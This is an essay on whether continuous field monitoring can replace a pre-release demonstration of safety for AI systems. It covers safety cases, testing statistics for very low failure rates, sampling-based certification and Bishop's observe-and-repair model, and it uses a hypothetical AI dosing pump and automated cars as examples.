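# Can continuous monitoring replace showing that an AI system is safe?

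## What it means to demonstrate safety and what it means to monitor

Regulators of technologies that can injure or kill people, such as aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, have two broad ways to reduce the risk. They can require a demonstration of safety, which means the regulator must accept evidence and argument that a system's risk is tolerable before anyone puts it into use. They can also rely on field monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on systems in use so that people can correct, restrict or withdraw them. Civil aviation uses both. An aircraft type needs approval before it carries passengers, and afterwards operators report incidents, investigators examine them, and the regulator can order a correction or ground the fleet.

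AI makes safety harder to demonstrate. Engineers of flight-control software reach high confidence partly because they understand how the design behaves. A machine-learning component learns its behaviour from training examples, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that nobody yet understands such components well enough to assure them in the same way. A regulator who cannot get a strong demonstration might let monitoring take its place. Whether that is wise depends on the kind of monitoring and how much of the demonstration it replaces.

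### Hazard, risk and failure rate

*ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives new inspectors the example of water on a staircase. The water is a hazard, even if nobody slips, because it can cause harm. The risk combines how likely that harm is with how bad it would be. A puddle three steps above a carpeted landing and a puddle at the top of a steep stone flight may cause equally many slips, but the risk is greater on the stone stairs.

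A failure rate expresses likelihood as the expected number of failures per hour, mile or other unit of use. Suppose people go down a wet office staircase 500 times a day and slip once in every 10,000 descents. If each slip counts as a failure, there is one about every 20 working days. If one slip in 200 breaks a bone, there is a fracture about once in 16 years, and the staff may well think the stairs harmless. If 1,000 buildings have the same wet staircase, somebody breaks a bone about every four working days, although no single staircase is more dangerous than before. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, an introductory guide from the British government's defence laboratory, treats this as exposure, which grows with the number of systems and the time they spend in use. Exposure matters a great deal for software, because a developer can copy it to a million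 users in a day.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), guidance from the international standards bodies for people who write standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, given the current values of society, so "safe" does not mean free of risk. *Safety aspects* uses "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, but HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) distinguishes them. For HSE, a tolerable risk is one that society is willing to live with for some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly, though individuals may still object to bearing it.

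HSE also suggests upper limits on the tolerable yearly risk of death, which are 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk must reduce it until any further step would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. The owner of the wet staircase, for example, must mend the leak but perhaps need not rebuild the stairs. HSE adds that its upper limits seldom decide a case, because public concern about a hazard usually matters more. The framework is old, but HSE said in June 2025 that it does not intend to change the principles. AI applications have no settled place on any such scale, and Bloomfield and Rushby call for more analysis of the applications' risks before anyone assigns them one.

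### Safety cases and prescriptive standards

A safety case is the most explicit way to demonstrate safety. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, quoting a British military standard, defines it as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Because the argument is limited to that application and environment, a case for a dosing system on adult wards gives no support for using the same system on newborns.

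An invented system of this kind shows how the parts fit together. An AI reads a patient's weight, blood results and kidney function from the hospital record and sets the rate of an infusion pump. The developer's top claim is that the system will give fewer than one harmful dose per million on the adult wards of one hospital. This claim rests on smaller ones: that the analysts have found the ways a dose can do harm, that the record reaches the AI without corruption, and that the AI chooses suitable doses. The evidence is whatever supports these smaller claims, such as a replay of 50,000 past cases in which pharmacists found no harmful dose. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the smaller claims and why those claims together establish the top claim.

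Most of the difficulty is in the argument. In a later paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) separate what was measured from the useful claim drawn from it. The replay measured 50,000 past cases. The useful claim is about future patients, so it also needs evidence that those patients will resemble the past ones, that the old records were right, and that the pharmacists would have noticed a bad dose. Even then, testing alone cannot establish failure rates this low, so the developer adds a simple program between the AI and the pump that refuses any dose above a ceiling for the patient's weight. Engineers can analyse that program completely, but a sceptical reviewer will object that a ceiling does nothing for a patient who gets too little of the drug. Bloomfield and Rushby call a recorded doubt like this a defeater, and they want the developer either to refute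 it or to accept it openly as remaining risk. A finished case then supports separate judgements about how safe the system is and how confident the assessor can be in that estimate.

In certification against a prescriptive standard, the standard sets out in advance what the maker must do (a minimum depth of stair tread, for example, or a specified set of software tests), and the certifier checks that the maker has done it. This is cheaper than a safety case and easier to apply consistently. The standard's writers had to judge earlier, for the products they knew, whether meeting the standard would make a product safe enough. With a safety case, the developer and its assessors must make that judgement for the particular system and setting. HSE prefers to set goals rather than prescribe, because goals leave room for new methods, but it concedes that this requires more judgement from everyone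 involved. In practice, the two approaches mix. HSE expects firms to follow recognised good practice where it exists, or to show that their alternative controls the risk at least as well. Where a new technology has no such practice, firms have to reason from the risk itself. Much of AI is in that position, which helps to explain why researchers have also taken up safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models.

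### Three activities called monitoring

Engineers and officials also use "monitoring" to mean things other than field monitoring. A runtime monitor is a component that checks a system while it runs and can block an action or switch to a safe fallback. Control monitoring, a familiar practice in cloud security, is repeated checking that required safeguards are still in place. The dosing system could have all three.

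| | Field monitoring | Runtime monitor | Control monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dosing example | Staff collect overdose reports and compare outcomes across wards | The dose ceiling checks each instruction to the pump | Automated checks confirm that the ceiling is switched on and the approved version is installed |
| Who acts on the signal | The developer, the hospital or the regulator | The machine itself | The hospital's technical staff or an automated repair tool |
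| How fast | Days to months | Fractions of a second to seconds | Minutes to days |
| Has harm already occurred? | Often, though near misses can give warning | No, if the monitor works | Unknown: the check does not measure harm |

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault, such as a programming mistake, produces an error, which is an incorrect value inside the system. An uncorrected error may lead to a failure, which can be safe or unsafe. When the AI misreads a kidney result, the wrong value in its memory is an error. If the pump then stops and sounds an alarm, the failure is probably safe, provided that a nurse comes in time. If the patient receives ten times the right dose, the failure is unsafe. A runtime monitor acts after an error to prevent an unsafe failure. Much of field monitoring takes place after a failure, to prevent the next one.

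Monitoring can prompt action sooner when people choose the right things to count. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a supporting claim in the safety case still holds. Their example is a self-driving car that should keep one metre away from pedestrians. If the car often comes closer, something is wrong with the car or the reasoning about it, even if it has hit nobody. The hospital could likewise count how often the dose ceiling blocks a request from the AI. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, a proposal from a British transport research body for automated vehicles, also ties reporting to the safety case. An event that invalidates the case goes to the regulator immediately, while other monitoring data go in periodic reports. In both schemes, monitoring depends on an earlier demonstration, because somebody had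 to write down the expected behaviour before anyone could notice a departure from it.

A runtime monitor is tied even more closely to the demonstration of safety, because it is part of the system. The dose ceiling protects the first patient only if it works on the first day, so evidence that it works has to exist before release. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that checks and fallbacks add complexity and can introduce new hazards. For example, a ceiling that stops the pump on a false alarm deprives a patient of a drug.

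Control monitoring offers the least direct evidence about safety. Every check can pass, with the dose ceiling active and the correct version installed, while the AI keeps underdosing patients with a rare kidney disease. The checks establish that the conditions someone else's safety argument depends on still hold. Without such an argument, they establish very little about harm.

### Three kinds of substitution

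Proposals to replace demonstration with monitoring differ in how much demonstration they would replace. Under full substitution, field monitoring replaces the first demonstration. On release day, the regulator of the dosing system would have the developer's name, a product description, a plan for collecting incident reports and perhaps a legal power to order withdrawal. It would have no accepted estimate of how often the system gives a harmful dose until monitoring produced one from patients already being treated.

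Partial substitution means accepting a weaker initial demonstration of safety because the system starts in limited use under monitoring. Suppose the developer has evidence for a rate of one harmful dose in 10,000, a hundred times worse than its eventual target, and asks to begin on one ward that gives 20 doses a day. The ward would give 7,300 doses in the first year, so the regulator would expect fewer than one harmful dose. At the same rate, a national service giving 200,000 doses a day would produce 20 harmful doses daily, compared with one every five days at the target rate. At release, the regulator would have a real but modest safety case, a limit on where the hospital may use the system, and conditions for expansion that depend on what the monitoring finds.

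These figures describe total harm, which is different from the risk to an individual patient. Each dose on the pilot ward may carry a hundred times the risk that later patients will face, no matter how few patients are on the ward.

The last variety, substitution for re-approval, leaves the first demonstration of safety intact. When version one is released, the regulator would have its full safety case and an agreement on which later changes the developer may make without a new approval and how it will monitor them. When version two arrives, the regulator has a safety case for a system the hospital has stopped using, plus field data to show whether the case's conclusions still apply. Dstl advises renewed testing after every change to the data, the algorithm or the hardware. Substitution for re-approval can follow that advice, since the developer may still test each version, but the new version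 is used on patients without the regulator first accepting the results.

### The dispute

On one view, only evidence from real use counts for complex systems. There are good reasons for this view. Many serious accidents come from unexpected interactions among parts that each work as designed, which testing the parts will not reveal. People also use systems in ways designers never imagined. In their 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements, and that investigators traced the failures to the requirements themselves, because engineers had misunderstood the aircraft and its surroundings before release. A hospital is hardly a simpler environment. Delaying release can also harm patients, if the dosing system would have made fewer mistakes than the tired doctors it replaces.

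A statistical model by Peter Bishop, cited by Bloomfield and Rushby, also supports learning from failures. In the model, finding and repairing faults markedly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps flying after a fault is found and some repairs are imperfect. But Bloomfield and Rushby present it as a model of commercial aviation, where the aircraft have passed a demanding approval, designers must ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, and the law requires prompt reporting. The model is therefore good evidence for adding monitoring to a demonstration of safety, but it does not show that the demonstration is unnecessary.

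Opponents reply that monitoring without prior evidence makes the public the test subjects. The patients on the first ward did not volunteer for an experiment, and a later correction does not help someone who has already died. HSE's stricter limit for people exposed to a risk by others rests on a related intuition about fairness. Severity also matters. Bloomfield and Rushby consider learning by doing suitable where some failures are acceptable, but unsuitable as the main defence where harm would be irreversible or have serious consequences for society.

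The sharpest exchange is about starting with a small deployment. Bloomfield and Rushby defend bootstrapping, in which the developer first seeks confidence that a few systems will be safe for one year, then uses that year's experience to support a longer and wider second period. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist, objects to bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulating experience, and points out that early adopters bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree about early adopters, but consider the arrangement ethical if the risk is already tolerable on the first day and experience only lowers the estimate. By their account, Koopman accepts the method when it starts from justified prior confidence.

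That disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest, and it centres on where the prior confidence comes from. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby do not expect to get it from understanding the machine-learned part, at least for now. They would rather get it from conventionally engineered guards around that part. A dose ceiling is easy to build, but a guard for a car that has to recognise pedestrians is much harder, because the guard may also need machine learning to detect them.

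## Why testing before release cannot show very low failure rates

The dosing system produced no harmful doses in a replay of 50,000 past cases, but that is far too few cases to show that it meets its target of fewer than one harmful dose per million.

Suppose that a system fails at random, at a constant rate of r failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). For t = 3/r, this chance is about 5%, because e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. An assessor who sees no failures in 3/r hours can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r. For 99% confidence, the chance must fall to 1%, which takes about 4.6/r hours. The same multiples apply when use is measured in doses, miles or any other unit.

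Supporting a claim of one harmful dose per million therefore takes 3 million doses in a row without harm. The replay of 50,000 cases supports a claim of only about one in 17,000. A ward that gives 20 doses a day would need 411 years to reach 3 million.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that 95% confidence means a system that fails more often than claimed would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test without a failure. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of meeting the claimed rate. That chance also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

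These figures also assume the best case, in which the test produces no failures. A single failure raises the required test time at 95% confidence from 3/r to about 4.7/r. If the developer then repairs the fault, the hours already run were on a version that nobody will use.

Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the same multiples for industrial software but warns that they hold only if the test inputs follow the same distribution as the inputs in later use and somebody notices every failure. In one of his examples, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode. The supplier's operating records don't contain that combination, so the software looks reliable. It will fail occasionally for a customer whose plant sometimes produces the combination, even though the inputs otherwise match the records. In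 another case, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite positioning signals, but the software soon stopped working as intended after the assessors switched on a jammer.

### Aircraft and cars

In civil aviation, catastrophic failures are supposed to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft probably carries many critical systems. To show that a system meets this target at 95% confidence, a test would have to run for 3 billion hours without failure, which is about 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on 1,000 machines.

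Deaths on the road are far more frequent but still too rare to test for. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock start from the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that it does no worse. One hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Since real cars will sometimes kill someone, Kalra and Paddock also calculate that a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to show that its death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The same 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive that far.

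| Event and claimed rate | Failure-free use needed at 95% confidence | At 99% | Time needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash, 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles | 2.4 million miles | 1 month with 100 cars |
| Road death, 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 422 million miles | 12.5 years with 100 cars |
| Harmful dose, 1 per million | 3 million doses | 4.6 million doses | 411 years on one ward |
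| Catastrophic failure, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours | 342,000 years on one machine |

Testing for crashes instead of deaths might avoid the problem in the first row. Bishop (2016) suggests this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. By his estimate, 100 cars could do that in a year by driving 10,000 miles each, and seat belts and air bags will keep many crashes from becoming fatal whoever is driving. However, using crashes to estimate deaths assumes that an automated car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. A car that rarely has minor collisions but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian when driving fast would have a low crash rate but a high death rate.

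### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief in each possible failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. Their first observer treats every failure rate as equally plausible, to represent ignorance. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will last another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without a failure, the observer therefore gives the system an even chance of lasting a thousand more, and about a one in a thousand chance of lasting a million more.

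They admit that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also work out what a better-informed observer would have to believe before the test. Suppose the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and the test lasts a thousand hours. In one of their examples, an observer who puts that chance at 50% after the test must have put it at 46% beforehand, so nearly all the confidence has to come from something other than the test.

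Repairing faults during testing does not show that a system's failure rate is very low. Littlewood and Strigini analyse failure data from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time rose almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers find the common faults early, and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers can rule that out only by starting another long test.

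In the 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli extend one such improvement curve. Testers had removed six bugs from a small experimental program. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 before the program's probability of failing during a ten-hour flight fell to 10⁻⁹, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

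Redundancy does little to solve this problem. Separate teams can write several versions of a program, and a voting device can take the majority answer. If each version failed once in a million runs, and the failures were independent, two of three versions would fail together about three times in a trillion. But separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same hard inputs. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would allow. Joint failures can also be too rare to observe but frequent enough to matter. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.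 They call this a "terrible bind" because engineers must either accept less demanding requirements or give up measuring reliability by experiment.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* found their basic message still valid. Fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the results can still be doubted because the simulator may be wrong, or the test oracle, which is whatever decides that an answer was right. They also explained that the lowest failure rate that can be shown depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, correcting readers who thought they had proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues similarly that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in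 every case.

Testing can most easily show a very low failure rate in systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second. A controller that reads its sensors ten times a second would need more than a million years of testing, and a device that acts once a day would need about 16 months. They warn that each test usually takes longer for slow systems, but the comparison helps explain why an emergency shutdown device is easier to assess than an autopilot.

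### How software gets approved anyway

Airliners still fly without 342,000 years of testing behind their software. DO-178, the aviation standard for such software, does not include a failure rate, because its writers concluded that no available method of estimating the probability of remaining errors was trustworthy enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes the kind of evidence that certifiers of conventional software use instead: a traceable record of the whole development, a review of the source code, and an analysis of the paths through the program, sometimes with a proof that it meets its specification.

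Littlewood and Strigini object that the standard, in their paraphrase, requires a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, accepts "some other, insufficient method of certification". They apply the same reasoning to development methods as to test hours. If all n systems built with a method were reliable enough, an observer with no other knowledge should put the probability that the next one will also be reliable enough at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance that the next system falls short is still 1 in 12.

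In the accident record that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, no modern airliner has been lost because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. Butler and Finelli had expected major disasters to become more frequent unless methods changed a great deal. Good engineering practice seems to achieve more than anyone can demonstrate in advance. Littlewood and Strigini accept that it is a reasonable way to get good results, but in 2011 they complained that hardly anyone had collected evidence on how well each practice works.

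For a machine-learning component, much of this evidence is missing. Code review needs logic a person can follow, but a neural network's behaviour is spread over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Mathematical proof works on small networks, but according to Levy and Perl it becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. Proof and review also need a specification to check against. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which covers machines controlled by learned software, observes that their safety requirements are rarely given as complete formal specifications. For example, nobody can state exactly which patterns of pixels are pedestrians, which is a large part of why developers use machine learning to recognise them.

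Testing is also limited because it is hard to know whether the test data represent later use. Any software may treat two similar inputs differently, but an analyst can read conventional code to see where it branches. With a neural network, the tester has to guess which differences matter. Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes to the wording or layout of harmful requests switched leading language models between refusing and complying at rates of 5 to 20%. A test set in one format would have predicted behaviour in another poorly.

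### A proposal to certify AI by sampling

Levy and Perl propose a statistical test to fill the gap. A public authority would first set a tolerable failure probability and the range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, that the system must withstand. The developer would then take a sample of inputs, disturb each one at random many times, and record how close the network came to a wrong answer. Their tool fits a bell curve to these scores and uses it to estimate the probability of an error. It averages these probabilities over the sample and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true average. The system passes if the total is within the authority's threshold. Their example is the camera of an automatic emergency brake, with a threshold of 10⁻⁹.

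They note that the inequality lets a developer calculate in advance the sample size needed for a threshold of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but they do not give the result. For quantities between 0 and 1, the chance that the sample average understates the true average by a margin m or more is at most e^(−2nm²), where n is the sample size. Setting this to 1% gives n = ln 100/(2m²). The margin cannot exceed the threshold of 10⁻⁹, so n must be at least about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer processing a million images a second would need about 73,000 years, and longer if it also processed the many disturbed copies of each image.

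The required sample is so large because Hoeffding's inequality does not use the fact that averages near zero fluctuate less. The sample therefore grows with 1/r², whereas in failure-free testing it grows with 1/r. Failure-free testing would take 4.6 billion images without an error, which the same computer would process in 77 minutes. But someone would still have to find 4.6 billion independent, representative and correctly labelled street scenes. The threshold also applies per hour, and a camera that takes ten images a second must be right 36,000 times an hour.

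A larger sample would not fix the method's other weaknesses. In one validation on a language model, Levy and Perl's estimate of the error probability was off by 0.17 percentage points. That is good accuracy for errors that occur 5% of the time, but the discrepancy is more than a million times the 10⁻⁹ threshold. The procedure also starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, so it never counts pedestrians whom the network misses outright. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is conservative, that the bell curve does not always fit, and that they have yet to validate the scheme on a real braking system. The method is more practical at modest thresholds. For one failure in 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality requires 2.3 million images. Their first stage is useful at any threshold, because it would make an authority state publicly what failure rate it accepts.

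### "It cannot be demonstrated, so monitor it instead"

These numbers can lead people to conclude that regulators should release the system and monitor it. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, comes close to this view. Kalra writes that "widespread deployment will be the true test", because 10,000 cars would cover in six weeks the miles that would take 100 cars more than 12 years. Kalra also warns that overly strict standards might prevent that deployment from ever happening.

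The arithmetic is right, but the miles accumulate faster only because more people are exposed to the risk. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, about three people would die over 275 million miles. Human drivers covering the same distance each day as the fleet would cause about one death every 15 days. If the cars were ten times as dangerous, they would probably kill four or five people in their first week. Field monitoring can reveal a very bad system quickly, but in this case it does so by counting deaths.

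For rarer failures, even monitoring cannot show that the rate is low enough. The 1,000 aircraft in Littlewood and Strigini's example fly about 100 million hours in 30 years. If none of them suffered a catastrophic failure, the record would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 3 in 100 million hours, which is 30 times the required rate. The airlines would have scrapped the fleet before anyone could confirm that it met the requirement. Monitoring therefore needs a different justification, such as keeping the total harm small by helping people find and repair faults quickly.

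Testing is also seldom the only evidence, which weakens the premise. Zhao and colleagues recalculated the 275-million-mile requirement with conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable starting belief the assessor can justify. The requirement falls to 69 million miles if the assessor has good grounds to be 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and rises to 476 million if that confidence is only 10%. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, along with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

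### Other conclusions from the same arithmetic

Engineers can rely less on a system whose safety nobody can demonstrate, instead of monitoring it. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check a claim of that failure rate, because 46,000 demands without a failure support it at 99% confidence. If the plant needs a lower risk, separate protection has to provide the further reduction. Even so, Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the protection system of a proposed British reactor had a target of 10⁻⁹ per demand, a hundred times stricter than the target for Sizewell B 20 years earlier.

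Designers can also change the architecture so that safety does not depend on the part nobody can assess. In *Design for Validation*, another NASA paper, Johnson and Butler argue that accurate reliability analysis is possible only if few components interact and their failures are simple to model. Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommend putting the safety functions into simple subsystems that are as independent as possible of the main controls. The dose ceiling is a guard of this kind. After Knight and Leveson's experiment, though, designers should not multiply the guard's failure rate by the AI's without evidence that the two fail independently.

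If neither approach is enough, the system can stay out of service. Littlewood and Strigini are sceptical of replacing part of an installation that is already safe enough with a computer that needs ultra-high reliability. They are more open to computers where the present alternative is poor. Human surgeons fail quite often, so a surgical robot could reduce harm with only moderate reliability, and testing can support a claim of moderate reliability. In 2011 they also allowed for less stringent requirements for some systems at the beginning of their working life. They wanted authorities to make that choice openly, as a political decision about acceptable risk, without overstating the technical evidence to justify it.

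## The argument that observing and repairing failures is enough

Monitoring cannot confirm a failure rate as low as one per billion hours, but the observe-and-repair argument does not require it to. When engineers find a fault, they can remove it from every copy of the software, so each fault can cause only a limited number of failures. If few of those failures lead to accidents, total harm stays small, even if nobody knew the failure rate at the start.

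Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, gives the argument its most exact form, in a model of commercial aviation that Bloomfield and Rushby cite. Bishop starts from the fact that aircraft are much safer than tests can show. Suppose tests can show only that a critical flight system fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours. With 100 such systems on each airliner and 50 million flight hours a year worldwide, that limit would allow up to 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number was about 40, from all causes.

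### Why the failure rate drops out

Each time a given fault causes a dangerous failure, engineers investigate. They diagnose the fault with probability p_diag and, if they succeed, repair it correctly with probability p_repair. The product, p_fix, is the probability that any one failure leads to a successful repair. Bishop assumes that p_fix is the same after every failure and that nobody uses the system while the engineers are working on it.

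Let E be the expected number of failures before the fault is gone. There is one failure to begin with, and with probability 1 − p_fix the engineers are then back where they started. So E = 1 + (1 − p_fix)E, which gives E = 1/p_fix. If the software has N dangerous faults, the expected number of failures is at most N/p_fix. Some dangerous failures do no harm, because a pilot or a backup system copes. If p_acc is the probability that a dangerous failure causes an accident, the expected number of accidents over the life of the whole fleet is at most

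N × p_acc / p_fix.

The failure rate does not appear in this formula. Someone who rolls a die until a six comes up needs six rolls on average, whether they roll once a second or once a year. Likewise, a rare fault takes longer than a frequent one to cause its failures, but both cause 1/p_fix failures on average if the system stays in use long enough.

This is useful because estimates of the failure rate can be badly wrong. If engineers misunderstood the conditions the system would work in, their tests will omit the same conditions as their design, and the rate they measure will be too low. Bishop's bound still holds if N includes mistakes in the specification.

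### The avionics example

Bishop illustrates the bound with an invented avionics product. He sets N at 1 because he expects thorough testing and analysis to leave very few dangerous faults. He sets p_fix at 0.1 because investigators must reconstruct an in-flight failure from recorded data and will often not find the cause. He sets p_acc at 0.001 because designers build aircraft to tolerate the failure of a component. The result is 10 expected failures and 0.01 expected accidents over the life of the fleet.

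Bishop then assumes that the fleet keeps flying during repairs. The maker sells ten units a month, each unit operates 60% of the time, and the software fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours. At these rates, the fleet takes almost seven months to have ten failures. If each repair takes three months, the growing fleet has about 11 more failures in the meantime, and the expected number of accidents rises to 0.021. He concludes there is a 98% chance that the software never causes an accident.

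He estimates that the accident rate, averaged over five years of sales, is no more than 1.3 per billion hours, close to the aviation target of one. Without repairs, it would be 100 per billion. This average assumes 16 million operating hours, but his formula for fleet growth gives about 8 million, which doubles the rate to roughly 2.7 per billion. Repair still reduces the rate by a factor of nearly 40.

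The result is much more sensitive to the other inputs. The last four rows of this table are hypothetical variations on Bishop's example in which use stops during repairs.

| Assumptions | Expected failures | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop's values, use stopped during repairs | 10 | 0.01 |
| Bishop's values, three-month repairs, use continues | 21 | 0.021 |
| Half of dangerous failures cause an accident (p_acc = 0.5) | 10 | 5 |
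| 100 dangerous faults (N = 100) | 1,000 | 1 |
| Both of these changes together | 1,000 | 500 |
| One failure in 100 leads to a repair (p_fix = 0.01) | 100 | 0.1 |

Bishop wanted an argument that could convince a regulator before a system enters service. The developer no longer has to demonstrate a tiny failure rate, but does have to justify the values of N, p_acc and p_fix in advance. Bishop suggests estimating N from experience with similar systems, for example from the corrective directives that the US aviation regulator issues, and calls for more research on how to quantify the inputs.

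### Six conditions

The argument works only if dangerous failures are rarely catastrophic, people notice and report them, and engineers can diagnose the causes. Repairs also have to work without adding new faults, use of the system has to stop or stay limited until they are made, and the higher risk to early users has to be acceptable.

An aircraft usually survives a dangerous failure because it has standby systems and pilots. Bishop cites studies in which diverse software reduced dangerous failures by no more than a factor of 100, and he allows another factor of ten for human intervention under stress. An AI system that acts directly on a patient or near a pedestrian may have no comparable protection. Its developer also can't learn p_acc, the probability that a dangerous failure causes an accident, from experience in time. Showing at 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous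 failures is catastrophic would take about 3,000 of them without an accident, and Bishop's example produces only ten. The best reply is that engineers can design for a low p_acc before release. Bishop estimates that a backup using different technology might double the cost but reduce p_acc by orders of magnitude. Ordinary testing can also show that a backup fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

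Nobody repairs a fault if its failures go unnoticed. When the dosing system gives a patient too little of a drug, the staff may think that the disease is getting worse. If they report one such failure in ten, p_fix falls by a factor of ten and the expected number of failures rises by the same factor. Some failures are hard to recognise even when people look for them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) points out that if a safety monitor makes a car brake and no accident follows, this does not show that braking was necessary.

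Developers can respond by recording and checking the system's decisions instead of waiting for complaints. Salako and Muhammad describe a large American trial of collision warnings in which researchers recorded vehicle data ten times a second, along with video. Analysts later sorted the events into valid alerts, false alerts and missed alerts. This approach is promising for cars, where a recording often shows what the right decision was, but it is less helpful for detecting a slightly low dose.

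Bishop's argument requires a distinct fault for investigators to find, even if they find it only one time in ten. When a neural network misses 1,000 pedestrians, engineers may be unable to tell whether the misses have one cause or 1,000, in which case they cannot estimate N. An average value of p_fix can also mislead. Suppose that half of all faults have a p_fix of 0.19 and the other half have a p_fix of 0.01. The average is still 0.1, but the expected number of failures per fault is about 53 instead of 10, because the obscure faults keep causing failures. A defender of the argument can reply that people can sometimes stop a fault from doing harm without understanding it. For example, a hospital that learns that the AI underdoses patients with a rare kidney disease can stop using it for those patients.

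Repairs may also fail or make things worse. Bishop assumes that they add no new faults, and admits that this is a strong assumption. If each successful repair adds m new dangerous faults on average, engineers eventually have to remove N/(1 − m) faults instead of N. With m = 0.5, the bound on accidents doubles. With m = 1, there is no bound, because engineers create faults as fast as they remove them. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, warn against assuming that repairs reduce the failure rate of machine learning systems, or of mature and very complex conventional systems. The failure rate might only go up and down with no lasting improvement. This is probably the most serious objection to using the argument for AI. The best answer is to make the repair outside the learned component where possible. For example, engineers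 can lower the dose ceiling for patients with poor kidney function and analyse what that change does.

Stopping use during repairs can keep a system out of service for a long time. In Bishop's example, the operator would have to ground the fleet ten times, for a total of two and a half years if each investigation took three months. His calculation for delayed repairs provides a good reply, because continuing to fly raises the expected number of accidents only from 0.01 to 0.021. But that reply depends on the size of the fleet and makes the argument depend on the failure rate again, because with steady use, Bishop's bound on failures becomes N/p_fix plus the number of failures expected during one repair.

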